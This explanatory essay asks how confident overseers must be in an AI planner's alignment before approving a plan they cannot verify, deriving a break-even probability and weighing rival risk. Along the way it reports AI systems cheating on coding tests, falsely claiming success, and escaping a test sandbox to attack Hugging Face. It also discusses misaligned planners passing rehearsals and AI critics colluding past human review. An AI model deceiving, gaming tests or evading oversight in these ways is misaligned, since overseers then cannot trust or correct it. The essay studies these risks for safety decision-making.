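# How much confidence in an AI planner's alignment justifies acting on a plan no one can check

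## Unverifiable plans and the decision to approve one

An AI planner proposes a course of action, which people then approve and carry out. In everyday use, people can mostly check the proposal themselves. For example, a programmer reads the change a coding assistant suggests, runs the tests, and discards the change if it breaks something. Checking becomes harder when the planner is far better at planning than anyone who might review its work. Whoever is in charge must then decide whether to act on a plan without being able to tell from reading it whether it serves human interests or some purpose of the system's own.

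Researchers call a planner aligned if it tries to do what its overseers intend, and misaligned if it pursues aims that conflict with this. The terms describe aims, not skill, so an aligned planner can still make a disastrous mistake, and a misaligned one can be extremely good at its job. Misalignment is a concern because developers build modern systems by training a large neural network on examples and rewards, rather than by writing in its aims, so the resulting aims may differ from the ones they intended. People disagree about how likely that is. Rohin Shah, who heads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that he knows of no compelling argument that misalignment happens by default, though he finds it plausible enough to justify a lot of effort. Wiblin says most people in the field are more pessimistic.

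### Proposing, reviewing, approving

One common proposal for dealing with a powerful AI planner is to divide up its work. Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) describes an arrangement in which several AI models propose competing plans, other models criticize them, and separate agents carry out the chosen plan in limited steps, with budgets and schedules. In his *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), humans choose among the plans with help from competing AI advisers. Big organizations already work roughly like this. For example, a space agency can send a spacecraft to the Moon even though nobody there understands the whole craft.

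In this arrangement humans can veto a plan, but the veto protects people only if reviewers would use it on the harmful ones. Suppose a committee starts out thinking that a plan is as likely to be harmful as sound. If its reviewers approve 95 percent of sound plans and only 5 percent of harmful ones, their approval should raise the committee's confidence that the plan is sound to 95 percent. If they would also approve 90 percent of harmful plans, their approval should raise it to only about 51 percent, even though the approval process would look the same.

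A plan is unverifiable when its human judges cannot establish its consequences well enough to tell a good plan from a harmful one. A long or obscure plan can still be verifiable. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler expects AI systems to write software together with mathematical proofs that it works, and a computer can check such a proof even if no human reads the code. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls tasks like this "crisp" because they have a clear test of success, and calls tasks without one "fuzzy". Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, but on others people make systematic errors. Whether a large intervention would make the world safer looks like a fuzzy question of this second kind, and nobody can try the intervention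 out beforehand.

### Why the most valuable plans may be the hardest to check

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people could not check the plans they would most want from an AI planner. His argument appears in a 2022 list of dangers on the website of MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. The plan worth having, in his view, is one that stops everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. If people knew how to do that, they could do it now, so the plan has to draw on facts that the planner has worked out and its judges haven't. But the judges would need those facts to trace where the plan leads. He concludes that humans could not check any plan strong enough to do the job. He compares this to showing someone in the thirteenth century a perfectly accurate design for an air conditioner. They still wouldn't understand why cold air comes out, because the machine relies on physics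 that nobody knew then.

The argument here depends on the inference from "people could not have found this plan" to "people cannot check it", which does not hold in general. A finished sudoku, for example, is much easier to check than to solve. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* records how eight members of the team responded to Yudkowsky's list of these arguments in 2022. They largely agreed that a powerful AI searches through options that people can't foresee. The claim that no checkable output could save the world was among the most divisive on the list. One member rejected it because verifying is easier than generating. Another rejected its underlying assumption that the world would be saved by a single dramatic act.

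If the objection about the dramatic act is right, most of the problem goes away. People can read, argue about and revise plans for better regulation, agreements between developers and more safety research as they carry them out. If measures like these are enough, nobody needs to risk acting on a plan that can't be verified.

How far the objection about verification applies depends on the kinds of work a plan involves. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), separates work that people can test by experiment or formal proof from what he calls conceptual work, which people judge by thinking and arguing without ever seeing the answer. He gives philosophy and futurism as examples and considers the human record at judging them pretty weak. He also counts overall strategies for AI safety as conceptual work. A plan to secure the world would presumably involve both kinds.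 Engineers could test a device that detects unauthorized computing clusters, but a forecast of how a rival government will react to the device would be harder to test.

AI assistance helps reviewers check a plan, though how much is an open question. They can break the plan into small pieces or watch AI systems debate its weak points. Carlsmith worries that a huge team of average crowdworkers could not evaluate new string theory research even with all this help, and that experts checking a superhuman planner's work might be in the same position.

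A further difficulty arises even if the planner has no bad aims. Developers train AI systems partly on human approval, and Bowkis and colleagues point out that where human judgment is flawed, this training concentrates the remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They cite tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples. These figures need careful interpretation because the testers chose tasks with no honest solution and could measure the behavior only because it was detectable. If nobody could detect it on some other task, there would be no such figure, and people could easily mistake its absence for a good sign.

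Reviewers may also get worse at their job. A reader commenting on *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, a 2026 post about what happens after people put AIs in charge, argued that people can judge difficult work because they have done comparable work themselves. Once AIs do all of it, people gradually lose that competence, but their reviews still sound competent long after it is gone.

### When approving the plan means trusting the planner

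Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, approached the same problem by asking how anyone about to launch a powerful AI could know that the result would be good. He sorted the possible answers into three groups:

- **Judging the output.** People review the plan itself and become confident enough in it that the planner's aims no longer matter.
- **Understanding the cognition.** People may not know what the system will do, but they understand its internal reasoning well enough to know which outcomes it was looking for.
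- **Relying on precedent.** The system has done many similar tasks, its developers have corrected the failures, and the new task resembles the old ones closely enough.

Soares was pessimistic about all of these, though least so about understanding the cognition. His objection to judging the output goes further than Yudkowsky's. A real plan, he argued, is more like a tree than a story. It might begin with building a laboratory and running experiments, then continue with whatever the results suggest. Most of the branches don't exist yet when the committee meets, so approving the plan largely means agreeing to let the planner keep making the choices.

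Precedent is hard to rely on when judging a plan to secure the world. There is no harmless version to rehearse, and a misaligned system that could tell rehearsals from the real thing would have reason to behave well in the rehearsals.

When people can't judge a plan directly, they can still try to understand the planner's cognition or rely on precedent, but both methods provide evidence about the plan only through evidence about the planner. A committee that approves an unverifiable plan is therefore trusting its planner. Carlsmith makes a similar distinction between evaluating an output and evaluating the process behind it, using a string theory textbook as his example. A reader who can't follow the equations can still ask who wrote the book and whether they were trying to get it right. Carlsmith says this sort of evidence matters more as the ability to judge the output weakens. People usually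 have plenty of it about their human colleagues but much less about an AI.

Drexler, by contrast, thinks it is important that people can interpret proposals, and less important that they understand the processes behind them. He has also written that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection. A committee that followed this advice strictly would never trust a planner blindly, but it would also reject every plan of the kind Yudkowsky thinks is needed.

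His more ambitious answer is that nobody has to trust any single system. AI critics can examine what humans cannot, and they will find it hard to collude if there are many of them, they have different training and objectives, they can communicate only through narrow channels, and any one of them can expose the scheme. Yudkowsky's reply is that sufficiently capable systems could make a deal anyway, in which the critic lets another system's harmful design through in return for a share of what that system gains. Soares doubted that dividing the labor helps, because a component intelligent enough to do the hard part would pose the whole alignment problem by itself.

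Drexler's conditions seem to make a conspiracy harder, but critics can make the same mistake without conspiring. Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI systems with shared weights, data and training methods tend to make correlated errors, so ten favorable reviews from such systems may provide little more evidence than one. A diverse panel is still better than a lone planner, but the committee would be trusting the panel and would need some reason to think its members don't share a blind spot.

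### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

Daniel Kokotajlo distinguishes two ways of trusting an AI in *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026). In a trust handoff, people put an AI in a position where it could seriously harm them if it chose to, and rely on it not to. In a decision handoff, the AI's judgment determines what happens, even if a human formally signs off.

His small examples come from programming. Someone who lets an AI write most of a codebase, knowing that it could add security holes unnoticed, has handed over trust. An example of handing over decisions is accepting whatever the AI suggests unless it looks insane within two seconds. When the decisions handed over are large, he compares the human to a child king with a Grand Vizier. The king's word is law, but studying the vizier is the better way to predict whether the kingdom will go to war.

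An AI could be safe to trust but a poor choice to put in charge. Kokotajlo imagines a nonprofit board hiring a chief executive who would never lie to it and would step down the moment it asked. The board might still be wrong to hire her, because her priorities differ from its own and she would lead the organization in a direction the board didn't want.

Approving an unverifiable plan is almost by definition a trust handoff, because a harmful plan would have passed the same review. Whether it is also a decision handoff depends on how the approving committee uses its veto. In AI 2027, a fictional scenario that Kokotajlo uses for illustration, an oversight committee keeps full formal authority over a superintelligent system but raises no objection when the system negotiates a treaty with its Chinese counterpart. Whenever the committee objected in the past, the system patiently explained why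 the objection was wrong, and the committee eventually agreed. A reader of Kokotajlo's post proposed the term "epistemic handoff" for a related situation, in which a president makes every decision personally but gets all the briefings from the AI. A committee that understands a plan only through the planner's own explanations is in a similar position.

Another reader objected that the term "trust handoff" is vague. A company's employees could destroy it if they all acted together, yet nobody says that the shareholders have "handed off trust" to them. Kokotajlo partly accepted this, and his post already treats both handoffs as matters of degree. The vagueness matters less for a single plan, because somebody approves or rejects it at a definite moment.

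### A running case

Suppose one developer leads the field and a less careful rival is months behind. The leader's planner, which has behaved well in every test so far, proposes a program to secure the world against dangerous AI that others might build. Human and AI reviewers spend weeks on the program and find no fault, though the human reviewers admit that they can't follow most of it. They can confirm that certain early steps do what the planner says, but they can't say why the later steps should work or what else those steps might cause.

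The developer's leadership can approve the whole program, which would entrust so much to the planner that no one may be able to undo it. It can refuse, but then the rival or a later developer may deploy a dangerous system in a world without the protection the program might have given. It can approve only the steps its reviewers understand, though these may do little good without the rest. Or it can wait and use its lead time (how long it can hold off before a rival reaches comparable capability) to study the planner and the plan.

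## The break-even probability

The leadership in the running case has several options, but the arithmetic is easiest with only two of them: approving the whole program and refusing it. Either choice might end in catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. If the leadership cares only about avoiding that, it should choose whichever option makes it less likely. The comparison needs four probabilities:

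- p, the leadership's probability that the planner is aligned
- m, the probability of catastrophe after approval if the planner is misaligned
- e, the probability of catastrophe after approval if the planner is aligned
- r, the probability of catastrophe after refusal, mainly because someone else deploys a dangerous system

Approval can end badly in two ways. The planner may be misaligned, which has probability 1 - p, and its plan then leads to catastrophe with probability m. Or it may be aligned, with probability p, and the plan goes wrong anyway with probability e. Adding these together gives

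risk of approving = (1 - p)m + pe

Refusing carries a risk of r, so approval is the less risky choice when

(1 - p)m + pe < r

Multiplying out the left side turns this into m - p(m - e) < r, or p(m - e) > m - r. As long as a misaligned planner is more dangerous than an aligned one, m - e is positive, and dividing by it gives

p > (m - r)/(m - e)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, p*. Subtracting it from 1 gives (r - e)/(m - e), the largest chance of misalignment the leadership can accept. The numerator, r - e, is how much an aligned planner's plan would reduce the risk. If that reduction is small, the leadership can accept only a small chance that the planner is misaligned.

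### Numbers for the running case

Suppose m is 0.90 and e is 0.05. Nobody has measured either number, so these values are only meant to be plausible. A misaligned planner might fail, or might have a goal that happens not to harm people, so m is below 1. An aligned planner can make mistakes, so e is above 0.

| Risk of refusing (r) | Break-even probability (p*) | Largest acceptable chance of misalignment |
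|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | none | none |
| 0.05 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 94% | 6% |
| 0.30 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.60 | 35% | 65% |

At r = 0.30, a leadership that is 80 percent confident in its planner should approve, since approval carries a 22 percent risk of catastrophe and refusal 30 percent. If it is only 60 percent confident, approval carries a 39 percent risk and it should refuse. At r = 0.60, the formula can recommend approving a plan from a planner that is probably misaligned, because refusal is also very dangerous. At break-even, approval and refusal each carry a 60 percent risk of catastrophe.

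Many people feel that they would have to be almost certain about a superhuman planner before acting on a plan they couldn't check. The formula supports this when r is close to e, meaning that refusing is about as safe as acting on an aligned planner's plan. At r = 0.05, acting on even a perfectly trustworthy planner's plan is no safer than refusing. Below that, no level of confidence is enough, because even an aligned planner's plan would add risk.

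The value of e deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a committee that spends all its time on whether the planner is aligned could miss that the plan isn't very good. With r at 0.30, raising m from 0.90 to 1 raises p* only from 71 to 74 percent, but raising e from 0.05 to 0.20 raises it from 71 to 86 percent.

### Counting more than catastrophe

The formula so far treats every outcome as either a catastrophe or not one. To allow for degrees, let V_refuse be the expected value of refusing, and let V_aligned and V_misaligned be the expected values of approving a plan from an aligned and from a misaligned planner. The same algebra then gives

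p* = (V_refuse - V_misaligned)/(V_aligned - V_misaligned)

Scoring a catastrophe as 0 and an ordinary safe future as 1 gives the earlier result. At r = 0.30, the three values are 0.70, 0.95 and 0.10, so p* is again 71 percent.

Suppose the plan would also end most disease and poverty, making the future worth 2 if an aligned planner's plan succeeds. V_aligned doubles to 1.90, and p* drops to 33 percent. At r = 0.05, p* drops from 100 percent to 47 percent. This assumes that refusing gives up those benefits for good. If refusing only postpones them, V_refuse should include most of them too, and p* rises again.

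The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculates a break-even probability for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He measures outcomes in years of life. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Counting immediate death for everyone as 0 years, the break-even probability of success is 40/1,400, or about 3 percent, which Bostrom expresses as a tolerable risk of up to 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the break-even probability would be 40/60, or about 67 percent. He compares the choice to risky heart surgery for a patient who will die without it.

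The 3 percent depends heavily on whose lives count. Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations, and if refusing left humanity safe, including them would greatly increase V_refuse. Adding up life-years this way would also justify killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the remaining 3 percent could live 1,400 years each, since that averages 42 years per person. Most people would find that monstrous, so the rule seems incomplete.

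The possibility of outcomes worse than extinction raises the threshold. On his website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik describes "near misses", in which an AI gets human values almost right. For example, an AI told to fill the universe with happy minds might slightly misunderstand happiness and create enormous numbers of minds with severe mental illness. Suppose a misaligned planner has a 10 percent chance of producing such an outcome, an 80 percent chance of causing extinction and a 10 percent chance of doing no great harm. If the worst outcome scores -5, V_misaligned falls to -0.40 and p* rises from 71 to 81 percent. If it scores -20, p* rises to 91 percent.

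But a rival's misaligned system could produce near misses too. If the same share of catastrophes is worse than extinction whether we approve the plan or refuse it, p* returns to 71 percent, because the expected losses from approval and refusal grow by the same factor. So enormous stakes are not by themselves a reason to demand more confidence, but they become one if approval risks something worse than refusal does.

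### The treatment threshold in medicine

Doctors have used the same formula for decades. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced it to medicine in a 1975 paper, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, a study of malaria care in Burkina Faso. Their doctor suspects a disease, has no more tests to run, and must decide whether to treat. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the probability of disease above which the doctor should do so as

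1/(1 + B/H)

Here B is the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and H is the harm of treating one who doesn't. For the planner, being aligned corresponds to having the disease, because that is when acting helps. B is then r - e, H is m - r, and the expression simplifies to p*.

Thresholds in medicine vary widely. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing* contrasts malaria, which kills quickly and which doctors may treat even when it is not very likely, with a suspicious spot on the lung, where they want to be almost certain before giving chemotherapy. An example in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* assigns a loss of 95 to missing a disease, 15 to treating it, and 5 to treating a healthy person. The benefit of treating a sick patient is then 80 and the harm of treating a healthy one is 5, so a doctor should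 treat when the probability of disease is above 5/85, or about 6 percent. In the running case at r = 0.30, the harm of approving a misaligned planner's plan is 0.60 and the benefit of approving an aligned one's is 0.25, so the threshold is much higher.

The analogy with medicine fails when we ask where the numbers come from. In *Treatment Decisions*, Felder and Mayrhofer (2022) derive the threshold by assuming that the doctor knows how much a sick patient gains from treatment and how much a healthy one loses. Doctors can often make reasonable estimates because many people have already had the disease and taken the drug. Even then, as Djulbegovic and colleagues point out, nobody can know in advance what a treatment will do for a particular patient, so doctors have to rely on results from groups. There are no such results for superhuman planners, because nobody has yet carried out their programs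 for securing the world.

Doctors also make the decision repeatedly. A hospital that treats too readily will see the treatment harm healthy patients and can raise its threshold. The developer's leadership may decide only once, and if it decides wrongly, there may be nobody left to learn from the mistake. And a misaligned planner, unlike a tumor, may behave differently when someone is examining it.

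The medical work contains a useful warning about definitions. Djulbegovic and colleagues discuss patients who have had a blood clot and may take a drug to prevent another. Doctors diagnose a recurrence by finding a new clot, which is what the drug should prevent, so a calculation that uses the clot as both the disease and the bad outcome counts it twice. A committee could make a similar mistake if it called a planner aligned only when its plan turns out well, but still put 0.05 into the formula for e. Under that definition e is zero and p has to include the risk of honest error, so the committee would count that risk twice. Defining alignment by the planner's aims avoids the problem.

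### What the formula assumes

The formula treats planners as either aligned or misaligned, although alignment comes in degrees. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a financial adviser who charges fees that the client would rather not pay. The client hires the adviser anyway, because the adviser knows more. A planner like this is strictly speaking misaligned, but acting on its plans might be fairly safe.

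One way to handle this is to let m be an average over all the ways the planner might be misaligned, but that average can change as evidence comes in. Suppose m starts at 0.60, and testing then rules out the clumsier misaligned planners. The leadership becomes more confident that its planner is aligned, so p goes up. But if the planner is misaligned, it is now more likely to be a capable deceiver, so m also goes up, say to 0.90. With r at 0.30 and e at 0.05, p* rises from 55 to 71 percent. The tests may still have been worth running, but they raised p* as well as p.

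The formula also assumes that its inputs are known. Someone who goes by expected value can still use it when unsure of r, by taking the average. If r is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.55, the average is 0.30 and the break-even probability is 71 percent. Finding out which value is right would still be worth a lot, because at 0.05 the leadership has no reason to approve the plan, while at 0.55 it needs only 41 percent confidence.

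Another assumption is that the leadership makes a single yes-or-no decision, with no option to wait, run tests or approve part of the plan. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) adds a diagnostic test to the doctor's options, which replaces the single threshold with two. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, tests between the two, and treats without testing above the higher one.

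The values of m, e and r depend on the plan, so p* does too. Confidence high enough to justify acting on one plan may be too low for the next. In a related result, Herrmann and colleagues prove that being willing to hand an agent any decision at all requires near-perfect alignment, but handing over decisions of a particular kind can make sense even if the agent is significantly misaligned.

Finally, the formula relies on expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. *Rational decision making in medicine* presents expected utility theory, under which people should choose the option with the highest such average, as the basis of the treatment threshold. The first version of the formula has only two outcomes, so following the average just means choosing the smaller chance of catastrophe. Someone who decides once has as much reason to prefer a 22 percent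 chance to a 30 percent chance as someone who decides a thousand times. The common complaint that averages make sense only for gambles people repeat many times therefore has little force against this version.

### Risk aversion and unknown probabilities

For the same reason, risk aversion doesn't change the first version. It matters once outcomes have degrees, because a risk-averse person gives extra weight to avoiding the worst ones. In medicine this usually favors acting. Felder and Mayrhofer (2014), in *Risk Preferences*, find that risk aversion lowers the treatment threshold, because the worst result is leaving a sick patient untreated. With an AI planner that promises great benefits, the worst result may instead come from approving the plan.

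The acceptable risk of extinction can depend heavily on risk aversion. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) models an AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction for each year of use. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being (log utility), the best policy is to run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, which is higher but still standard, the best policy is to stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 percent.

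Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate something closer to p*. In their model, a misaligned AI kills everyone at once, an aligned one raises growth to as much as 30 percent a year, and forgoing AI is safe but leaves growth at 1.75 percent. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the break-even probability of alignment is 55 percent under log utility, 99.7 percent at a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.5, and 99.999 percent at 2. It rises so sharply because well-being has a ceiling once the coefficient exceeds 1, so even unlimited wealth can't make up for much risk of losing everything. Growiec and Prettner think a coefficient above 1 is more realistic for society as a whole, but they worry that the political leaders and company heads who would decide may be much less risk-averse.

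Both results concern prosperity and leave out the danger from rivals, so they are of little use in judging a plan meant to prevent a catastrophe. Jones also finds an exception. Even risk-averse people may accept considerable danger if AI makes people live longer, because the gain is then in the same units as the loss. This is close to Bostrom's argument.

Some people are also averse to not knowing the probabilities, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Berger, Bleichrodt and Eeckhoudt (2013) show in *Treatment decisions under ambiguity* that an ambiguity-averse doctor is more inclined to treat when the diagnosis is uncertain, but less inclined when the effect of the treatment is uncertain. A companion note, *Results under other ambiguity models*, extends this to an extreme rule under which people judge each option by the worst of the probabilities they consider possible.

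The leadership could apply that rule to its planner. Suppose it knows that r is 30 percent but can only place p between 60 and 90 percent. At the midpoint, 75 percent, approval carries a risk of about 26 percent and looks better than refusal. In the worst case, approval carries a risk of 39 percent, so under the rule the leadership refuses. But no one is likely to know r that precisely. If r could be anywhere from 15 to 45 percent, the worst case for refusal is 45 percent, and under the same rule the leadership approves.

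## The risk of refusing while others race ahead

In the running case, raising r from 0.10 to 0.60 lowered the break-even probability from 94 to 35 percent. The leadership therefore needs a way to estimate r, and it needs to know how much of r the planner's program would remove.

Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, describes an imaginary company called Magma. It has good reason to think it could, within a year, build AI able to automate most scientific and technical work, and it has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something similar. If Magma goes ahead, its systems may have aims of their own and overpower humanity, which Karnofsky calls action risk. If Magma holds back, someone else may deploy such systems, and a company willing to do that when Magma wasn't may well be less careful. He calls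 this inaction risk. The leadership in the running case faces the same two risks, though it is deciding on one plan and Magma is deciding whether to build and use a whole class of systems.

He calls the broader question of what such a company should do the "deployment problem". He hopes that at any given time the cautious developers, who take misalignment very seriously, can together contain the incautious ones, either by stopping them from deploying misaligned systems or by stopping those systems from causing a catastrophe. If the cautious developers gave up AI, the incautious ones would probably end up with the more powerful systems, but cautious developers who hurried might cause a catastrophe themselves. He compares this to a race through a minefield where a single mine could endanger all the racers.

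Refusing one plan is a much smaller step than giving up AI. The leader would keep its staff and systems, and could still use them for work that its reviewers can check, such as fixing security flaws or publishing safety methods. So r should be the risk that remains after the leader has done the best it can without the program, and a leader that assumes refusing means doing nothing will overestimate it.

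### What goes into r

The risk from rivals is the product of three probabilities:

- the chance that a rival deploys a system comparable to the leader's before the world has any protection against it, say 0.8
- the chance that this system is misaligned, say 0.5
- the chance that it then causes a catastrophe, say 0.75

Multiplying them gives 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.30, the value of r in most of the earlier examples. The second number should apply to developers that continue after the leader has refused, who are probably less careful than average.

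This calculation treats the rivals as a group. If there were two, each with an independent 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined risk would be 1 - (0.7 × 0.7), or 51 percent. But developers use similar training methods, so if one gets a misaligned system, the other probably will too, and the combined risk is likely between 30 and 51 percent.

Evidence on the first factor includes how much computing power rivals have and how fast their research is progressing. The leader's own security also matters, because a hacker who steals its trained network gets a comparable system without developing one.

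People disagree most about the second factor. Karnofsky assumes, for his scenario, that the most straightforward way of training very capable AI would produce systems that try to overpower humanity. Rohin Shah is not convinced. If the second factor is 0.1, r is only 0.06 and the break-even probability is 99 percent. If it is 0.9, r is 0.54 and the break-even probability is 42 percent. Two people could therefore reach opposite decisions in the running case while disagreeing only about this factor.

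Recent accidents provide some evidence about the second factor. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that every major AI lab had disclosed cyber incidents. In the best-known one, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to test their hacking ability, and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Overstepping limits during a hacking test is far less extreme than trying to take over the world, so these incidents don't show that the second factor is close to 1. But they make a very low value less plausible for a developer that tests less.

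Some developers might not bother to avoid misalignment even if it were easy. Karnofsky says the situation would look nerve-wracking even if making a powerful system safe took only about 10 percent more effort, because so many developers might try to build one without the extra effort.

The leadership's confidence in its own planner should also affect this factor. Suppose it learns that standard training methods produce aligned systems more often than it had feared. That is a reason to raise p, but the rival uses similar methods, so the second factor might fall from 0.5 to 0.3. This would lower r to 0.18 and raise the break-even probability from 71 to 85 percent. Good news about the leader's planner alone, such as a safety technique the rival doesn't use, would raise p without lowering r.

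The third factor depends on what a misaligned system could do and how well the world could defend itself. Karnofsky suggests that a sufficiently powerful system might need only free access to the internet, where it could exploit security flaws, copy itself and manipulate people into helping. Some of the necessary skills already exist. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, rates Astra as the first model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

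Hacking ability alone doesn't amount to a catastrophe, however. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, examined the models Anthropic had in mid-July and agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from them was low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). The estimate of 0.75 is for a much more capable future system, which nobody has tested. It is lower than m (0.90) because a rival's system would have to succeed against people trying to stop it, whereas the leader's planner would have people carrying out its program.

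### Approval has to remove the rivals' risk

Rivals may still be there after the leadership approves the program. The earlier examples set e, the risk under an aligned planner, at 0.05. That is reasonable only if the program stops the rivals completely, leaving the planner's own mistakes as the only risk.

Suppose the program only halves the danger from rivals, from 0.30 to 0.15. Even with an aligned planner, catastrophe is then avoided only if the program does not go wrong by itself (probability 0.95) and the rivals do not cause a catastrophe (probability 0.85). The risk under an aligned planner is therefore 1 - (0.95 × 0.85) ≈ 0.19, and the break-even probability rises from 71 to about 85 percent.

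If the program leaves all of the rivals' risk in place, it only adds the risk of the planner's mistakes. The total risk under an aligned planner is then 1 - (0.95 × 0.70) = 0.335, which is higher than the 0.30 risk of refusing. Approval is therefore never justified in this case, even if the leadership is certain that its planner is aligned.

| Share of the rivals' risk that remains | Risk under an aligned planner | Break-even probability |
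|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 71% |
| A quarter | 0.12 | 77% |
| Half | 0.19 | 85% |
| Three quarters | 0.26 | 94% |
| All | 0.335 | none |

With these numbers, and with m still at 0.90, no level of confidence in the planner could justify a program unless it removes at least about an eighth of the rivals' risk. So "someone else will do it anyway" is an incomplete argument for approval. The leadership also needs a reason to think the program would stop the rivals or reduce the harm if they went ahead.

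Karnofsky lists several ways a careful company's AI could help, and they affect different factors. It could help governments detect and stop dangerous projects, which would lower the chance that a rival deploys anything. It could improve safety research, which the company could share with competitors to make their systems less likely to be misaligned. Or it could make the world harder to attack, by repairing security flaws and by competing with misaligned systems for money and influence. Halving any one factor halves r, so a program that did only that would belong in the middle row of the table.

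The programs that remove the most risk may also be the most dangerous to entrust to a misaligned planner. A system that can stop every rival has a lot of power, and Karnofsky notes that using AI to enforce rules this way raises many other concerns. A modest program might need less confidence. Suppose a program that only repairs security flaws would halve the risk from rivals, with a 1 percent chance of going badly wrong under an aligned planner. Suppose also that m is only 0.40, because the program gives the planner little power. Most of that 0.40 is the danger from rivals that a misaligned planner would leave in place. The break-even probability is then about 41 percent, much lower than for the full program, even though the modest program does less good.

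Protection may also wear off. Karnofsky stresses that such a defense works only while the safe systems, and the people and resources behind them, are at least as powerful as the unsafe systems others might deploy. He pictures many rounds, each giving developers time to build the next generation of safe systems. A program that halves the danger this year may therefore do much less in three years unless the developer renews it, which could mean trusting a planner again.

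A program could even increase the danger from rivals. If a government learned that a foreign company was about to put its AI in charge of the world's security, it might rush its own system into use.

### The race in late 2026

The best public evidence about Chinese rivals concerns computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated that one of China's largest AI data centers has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. They counted the cooling units in satellite images to work out how much electricity the buildings could use, then combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales. The world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power, and they expect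 the Chinese site to stay far behind it until at least 2028.

One site could be misleading, but wider figures support the same conclusion. Cottier and Bye cite an estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Each chip has 0.76 times the computing power of an H100, so all of them together would provide less than Colossus 2 alone. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) think that export controls make Huawei unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030.

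This evidence lowers the first factor for Chinese developers, though perhaps by less than one would infer from the chip numbers. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) places China at the frontier of the race to build models, despite its shortage of chips. In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) reports that Chinese companies have kept up by using smuggled Nvidia chips, renting others abroad, and training on the outputs of American models. He says the US government and AI labs moved to block all three in November, and he puts the American lead at nine months, up from between three and six months. That is one commentator's estimate, and nine months may still be much less time than a program to secure the world would take.

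If an American company leads, its closest rival is probably another American company. Suppose the 0.8 in the running case came from a 70 percent chance that an American rival deploys a comparable system and, independently, a one-in-three chance that a Chinese one does. If the chip shortage cuts the Chinese developer's chance to 10 percent, the first factor falls only from 0.8 to 0.73. That makes r about 0.27 and raises the break-even probability from 71 to 74 percent. A large gap between the two countries may matter little to this decision if one of them has several strong competitors.

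Most of the evidence about the speed of AI research suggests that it is increasing. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. It found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

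The estimate is rough. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other labs. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster.

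In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that the effect on researchers must be much larger than a factor of two. Progress also depends on computing power for training models and testing ideas, so doubling the overall pace would take perhaps four to nine times as much research labor. Because ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, she raises her estimate to about ten times, though she is very uncertain. If better AI keeps speeding up the research that produces it, she says, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Earlier that week, Anthropic had written in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Cotra interprets the METR report to mean that the company has already crossed it.

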